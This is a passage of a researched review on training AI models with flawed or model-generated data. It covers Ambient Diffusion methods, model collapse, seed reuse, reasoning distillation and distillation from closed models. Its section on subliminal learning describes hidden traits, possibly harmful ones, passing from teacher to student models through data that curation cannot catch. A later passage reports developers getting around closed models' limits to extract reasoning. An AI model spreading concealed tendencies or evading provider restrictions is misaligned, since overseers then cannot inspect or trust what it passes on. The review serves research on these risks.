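All of these methods need a mathematical description of the damage, and none exists for the flaws in an AI-generated picture or a typical bad photograph from the web. Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) found a way around this requirement in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*. Dimakis is not an author, but Giannis Daras, Adam Klivans and Constantinos Daskalakis had all worked with him on the earlier papers.

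The researchers add known noise to hide the unknown damage. With enough added noise, a blurry photograph looks just like a sharp photograph with the same amount of noise. From that noise level up, they can treat it as a noisy sharp photograph and train on it with the 2024 formula.

To find the noise level above which blurry images can be used for training, Daras and colleagues train a classifier to tell good images from bad ones at every noise level. At low noise, it gives blurry images a probability close to 0 of being good. As the noise increases, this probability rises towards 0.5, which is pure guessing. They set the threshold at 0.45, and in one example with mild blur the classifier crossed it at σ = 1.64. The blurry images are then used to train the model only above that noise level. The classifier can also set a separate level for each image, which worked better than one level for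 all.

Noise helps because it brings the two distributions closer together. The paper measures the gap between them by their total variation distance, d_TV, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After noise of strength σ is added to both, the distance is at most d_TV × D/(2σ), where D is the largest possible distance between two data points. For data between 0 and 1, D = 1. If the original distance is 0.8, noise with σ = 2 then reduces it to at most 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, and noise with σ = 4 reduces it to at most 0.1.

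For real images the bound is very loose. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and if each runs from −1 to 1, D is about 111. At σ = 1.64 the bound is then 34 times the original distance, which is no help because the distance can never exceed 1. The theorem shows that enough noise brings the distributions together, but the classifier is needed to determine how much.

Using the bad images reduces variance but adds bias. Suppose we estimate an average from 25 good measurements, each with a typical random error of 10. The error of the average is about 10/√25 = 2. Adding 375 measurements with the same random error, but which are 1 too high on average, cuts the random error of the average to 10/√400 = 0.5 and introduces a bias of about 0.94. The combined error is roughly 1.1, so adding them improves the estimate. If they were 5 too high on average, the bias would be about 4.7 and it would be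 better to discard them.

Adding noise to images reduces both the bias and the random error, so it favours using the bad data only if the bias shrinks faster. The bound above is too weak to show this at moderate noise levels, since both errors fall roughly in proportion to 1/σ. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) later proved for a simplified Gaussian model that the distance between the two distributions falls faster, in proportion to 1/σ², if they agree on broad structure and differ only in fine detail.

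In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, Daras and colleagues heavily blurred 90% of the images. Training on all the images equally gave an FID of 45.32, training on only the clean 10% gave 8.79, and their new method gave 6.16.

Bad data can be useful at very low noise too. Removing faint noise requires only a small patch of the image, and a patch of cat fur can look much like a patch of dog fur. Adding cat pictures at low noise improved a dog-image model's score from 12.08 to 8.92.

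Daras and colleagues tested the method on generated images from DiffusionDB, a collection of 10.7 million pictures made by an outdated image generator. DiffusionDB supplied over a quarter of the training data for a small text-to-image model, alongside three better datasets. They used it only at noise levels above σ = 2, a value they chose by hand without the classifier or any tuning. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the FID fell from 12.37 to 10.61.

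Fine-tuning on the highest-quality subset, the usual remedy, did slightly better on FID, at 10.27. But the pictures it produced were less varied, scoring 3.22 on a measure of diversity against 3.65 for the new method. The prompts for the diversity comparison came from DiffusionDB, which probably favoured the new method because it had made fuller use of that dataset.

The baseline model, which scored 12.37, also trained on DiffusionDB, but at all noise levels. The experiment therefore shows that using generated images only at high noise works better than using them at every noise level, but it does not show that including them is better than leaving them out.

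Some bias always remains, because no finite amount of noise makes two different distributions identical. How well the method works also depends on what is wrong with the data. Noise hides fine detail first, so the method handles blur well. Colour shifts, low contrast, fog and missing regions affect the broad structure of an image, and hiding them takes so much noise that little useful information is left. The method should also work poorly on data from a generator that rarely produces certain subjects, since noise cannot add the missing images. This limitation matters for model collapse, which involves a loss of variety.

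Some of the same researchers have since let a model improve its own training set. In *Ambient Dataloops* (Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, 2026), the model partly cleans its training images and then trains on them again, treating them as still somewhat noisy in case the cleaning introduced errors. Dimakis is not an author of this paper either.

### Robots and text

Two further extensions from 2026 take the idea beyond images. Daras is a co-author of both and Dimakis of neither.

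Wei and colleagues at MIT applied the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. In one task, a robot had to sort red and blue blocks into bins. It had 50 correct demonstrations and 200 in which the blocks went into the wrong bins. Trained on the correct ones alone, it placed 61.0% of the blocks successfully. Training on all of them in the usual way reduced this to 22.7%, because the robot learned the wrong rule. When the researchers used the wrong demonstrations only at low noise, where the model learns small movements such as grasping, success rose to 93.3%. They chose the noise cutoff for this task by trying many values. The method also assumes that the fault is in the robot's actions, and does not yet handle differences in what the robot sees.

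In *Ambient Discrete Diffusion*, Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the words. Masking most of a text doesn't hide its subject, because a single remaining technical term can reveal it. They therefore did the opposite of the main method for images and used related but off-topic text only at low noise, where the model learns things like grammar and spelling that both subjects share.

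The gains were modest for text but much larger for proteins. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When adapting a model from mathematics to statistics abstracts, the method gave a perplexity of 18.06, compared with 19.88 for ordinary fine-tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity by about 2% on medical case reports and chemistry abstracts, but raised it very slightly on formal mathematics. For proteins, with only 197 examples of one family, the method raised the share of generated sequences that were new, likely to fold and part of the family from 35.8% to 63.3%.

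None of these papers tests the methods on reasoning traces. The student models in OpenThoughts generate text from left to right, so their training has no noise levels at which to include or exclude a flawed example. A diffusion language model does have noise levels, but a wrong solution is usually fluent in its details and wrong in its logic, so using it at low noise might teach the model notation and phrasing but not better reasoning. OpenThoughts' success in training 7B students on unchecked answers is not evidence for the Ambient methods either, because the team treated wrong answers the same as right ones.

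## Model collapse and other objections to training on model outputs

OpenThoughts trains language models on text that other models wrote, and Ambient Diffusion Omni can learn from generated pictures. The best-known argument that such training must eventually fail is model collapse, in which successive models learn from their predecessors' outputs and gradually lose information about the original data.

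### How collapse happens

Suppose one sentence in a dataset of 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model learns the frequency of every sentence perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and a second model trains on those. The chance that none of the new sentences mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the disease is missing from the second model's training data and from that of its successors. Common sentences last longer, but their frequencies also drift at random, and the drift stops only when every sentence is the same.

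*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) proves this for simple distributions of separate items. It also proves that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the spread shrinks to zero. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but the errors multiply. For example, overestimating it by 20% and then underestimating it by 20% leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the original variance. Real models may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure has its own biases, so later generations also produce things that were never in the data.

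In the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block, and the researchers trained the next generation on these continuations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original each time, performance fell only slightly. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the later generations had learned much of the task. Individual outputs could still be very bad. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

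The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the full range.

### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that nobody deletes the old internet data each time a new model comes out. They trained small language models on children's stories for five generations. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed set of "real" data stabilized the models even though that data was itself synthetic.

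Accumulation worked less well for an image model trained on faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. The first model fits T real examples with d inputs each, and every later model learns from labels that earlier models produced, with fresh noise of variance σ². After n generations, the expected error is:

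- σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n if new data replaces old data
- σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if it accumulates

After ten generations, the error is 10 times its starting value under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value, because generation i's data makes up only 1/i of the training data when it is added, so its contribution to the squared error scales as 1/i².

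Part of the benefit comes simply from having more data. The paper also considers replacing everything with a synthetic dataset that grows each time, which changes the terms from 1/i² to 1/i. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per generation and σ² = 1, the errors are:

| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
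| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Training can avoid collapse without benefiting from synthetic data. The first model, trained only on real data, has the lowest error in the table. Adding nine synthetic batches raised that error to 0.15, while nine more batches of real data would have cut it to about 0.01.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Different definitions of collapse help to reconcile this with the more optimistic result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count only ever-growing error as collapse. Dohmatob's group has used the word for a model that gains less from extra data than it should, which can happen even when error doesn't keep growing.

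Accumulation also requires ever larger training runs. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data each time. The error rose faster than with full accumulation but usually levelled off. The team also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Adding around a thousand synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 real ones or fewer, but with more real examples, synthetic ones almost always hurt. However, the team filtered the synthetic examples only by length, not by quality, and generated them with a copy of the same model that had trained on the real ones, so the model could learn little new from them.

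*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data fail to stop model collapse, although enough human data can prevent it.

### A software setting that speeds up collapse

Some of the fastest collapses may be partly due to a software setting called the random seed. Language models choose each word partly at random, and the seed determines the random numbers. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives every request in a batch the same random draws if they share a seed. If researchers reuse the seed with the next generation of the model, the same draws favor the same words again, and training has already made those words more likely.

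Liu and Han trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own output for three generations. The share of distinct four-word phrases fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when they reused one seed. It was 0.95 when they used a new shared seed each generation, and stayed above 0.99 when every request had its own seed. Seven of the eight models they tested lost most of their variety when the seed was reused, and none did with separate seeds.

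Separate seeds did not make self-training safe. Five of the models still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent. One eventually produced strings of brackets and punctuation, which scored as highly varied on the phrase count.

Kazdan and colleagues' code has the same problem. In one dataset they released, about three-quarters of the rows are texts that each appear 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not test how much this affected the published results. The problem does not affect the mathematics, but someone should repeat the language model experiments with separate seeds.

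Yarin Gal, a co-author of the Nature study, considers collapse important but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage suggested, according to Communications of the ACM (2025).

### Why reasoning distillation is a different case

Dimakis does not appear to have commented publicly on model collapse, but the reasoning datasets he worked on differ from the collapse experiments in two ways. First, the process normally has only one step, because the student does not go on to teach another model. Second, the teacher is a different model that can do something the student can't. In the collapse experiments, each model learned from a near-copy of itself, so training could make it worse but not better.

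Human-written questions are a limited safeguard against model collapse. Guha and colleagues took all the maths questions in OpenThoughts3 from a collection that a language model had generated, so models wrote both the question and the answer in about 70% of the dataset. Human prompts did not prevent collapse in the Nature study, where the models continued passages of real Wikipedia text.

Studies of model collapse usually test how well a model predicts the original text, while OpenThoughts tests whether it solves problems. A student model that lost half its ways of phrasing a proof would do worse on the first test but perhaps no worse on the second. OpenThoughts' high benchmark scores therefore do not rule out some loss of variety.

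OpenThoughts3 gained nothing significant from filtering answers, so checking synthetic data can't explain its success. Guha and colleagues attribute the largest gains to choosing question sources, filtering questions and choosing the teacher model. Checking is still a common explanation for why companies avoid collapse. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, published a few months after the Nature study, makes this argument and points to automatic tests for maths and code.

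Checking might still be useful in a loop. A wrong answer affects only one student in a single step, but over ten generations each student could pass its mistakes on to the next. Nobody seems to have run the OpenThoughts recipe over repeated generations, so it is unclear when filtering would start to matter.

Distillation may become more recursive as developers reuse each other's data. For example, the fully open model Olmo 3 used OpenThoughts data. This would still be closer to accumulating data than to replacing it, as long as developers keep adding new data and better teachers.

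### Ambient methods in a loop

The Ambient methods offer a more principled defence against model collapse because they limit how much a model can learn from generated data. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues designed Ambient Dataloops with collapse in mind. In this method, a model partly cleans its own training images, and each round treats the cleaned images as still noisy, so errors from one round have less influence on the next.

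The loop has to stop at the right time. In a test with mildly blurred images, three rounds gave the best result, and cleaning the images much further made the model considerably worse. With generated images from DiffusionDB, one round improved FID from 10.61 to 10.06.

The generated pictures in DiffusionDB seem to have helped even without special treatment. In the same paper, the researchers trained a model without them for a comparison with another method. It apparently scored 13.03, against 12.37 for a model that used the pictures at every noise level. The paper may have mislabelled the measure, but the model trained with the pictures did better on both measures it uses.

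The Ambient methods can discount bad data correctly only if they have some trusted clean data or the kind of corruption is known. Trusted data is becoming harder to find on the web. Shumailov and colleagues warn of a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected their text before language models were common.

### Inherited errors and hidden traits

Another objection is that a student can't surpass its teacher and will copy its faults. This isn't a strict limit, since the student also has its own earlier training and can learn from several teachers or from reinforcement learning. But the student does depend on what the teacher's outputs include. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that small distilled models are prone to hallucination and often fail on rare knowledge, though it cites research from 2023, which predates current reasoning recipes.

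QwQ could be the better teacher even for tests on which R1 was clearly stronger. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet student models trained on QwQ's maths answers averaged 53.2% on these two tests, while those trained on R1's averaged 46.7%. Both groups were probably too far below their teachers for the teachers' abilities to limit their scores much.

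Training on model outputs can also pass on traits that are not visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although owls never appeared in the data. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, and data curation would not catch them because a person or program reading the examples would find nothing to remove.

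In the original experiments, the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. A later post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, reports with some caveats that positive sentiment toward subjects such as New York City or Stalin can pass between model families through normal-looking text. OpenThinker3-7B and its teacher are both Qwen models but differ in size, so they don't strictly meet the original condition. Sky-T1 comes closer, since its teacher and student are Qwen models of the same size.

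Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) have raised some doubt about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the original weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones from training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out, compared with 8.9% before training.

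Nief and colleagues worked only with open-weight models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Some of the most reliable results in the original study came from that service, so their explanation may not cover every case. For reasoning traces, ordinary imitation is probably the larger risk, because the student copies thousands of words of the teacher's reasoning, including any visible biases.

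### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, argued in 2026 that distillation is becoming less important. His article *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* responds to the analyst Ben Thompson's claim that it is becoming more important. According to Lambert, developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to get a new model started, often with around a million prompts. They then go through a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of the final performance. Lambert also argues that using the strongest closed models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning would cost too much and help too little.

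Lambert gives no measurements, but the argument fits the general direction of the field. Distillation can still be necessary even if it accounts for a smaller share of the gains. In Raoof and colleagues' agent experiments, reinforcement learning barely improved a model that had not first learned from a teacher's examples. Lambert also expects distillation to remain useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American companies are far ahead. One of the newer techniques Lambert mentions is itself a kind of distillation, in which several teachers guide a student on its own attempts. The argument is therefore strongest for the simple recipe that OpenThoughts used.

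### Dependence on closed models

If the best teacher models are closed, open models may depend on companies that don't want their models distilled. Reuters (November 2026) explains in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, although distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

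Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Lambert doubts that it was the main reason. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in training, but Lambert says the number of samples was very small. He accepts that developers get around the intended limits of closed models to extract their reasoning, and says this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

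The OpenThoughts datasets partly avoid this objection because their reasoning comes from open-weight models. Lambert observes that projects like OpenThoughts have struggled to use the strongest teachers and that a smaller model often works best. If so, access to closed models matters less than it seems. But OpenThoughts3 used OpenAI models to select its questions. Its reasoning teacher, QwQ, comes from Alibaba, and R1, the teacher for the earlier OpenThoughts-114K, comes from DeepSeek. Both companies are among the accused. If their models learned from closed ones, OpenThoughts indirectly depends on closed models. Outsiders can't check, because neither company has published the training data.
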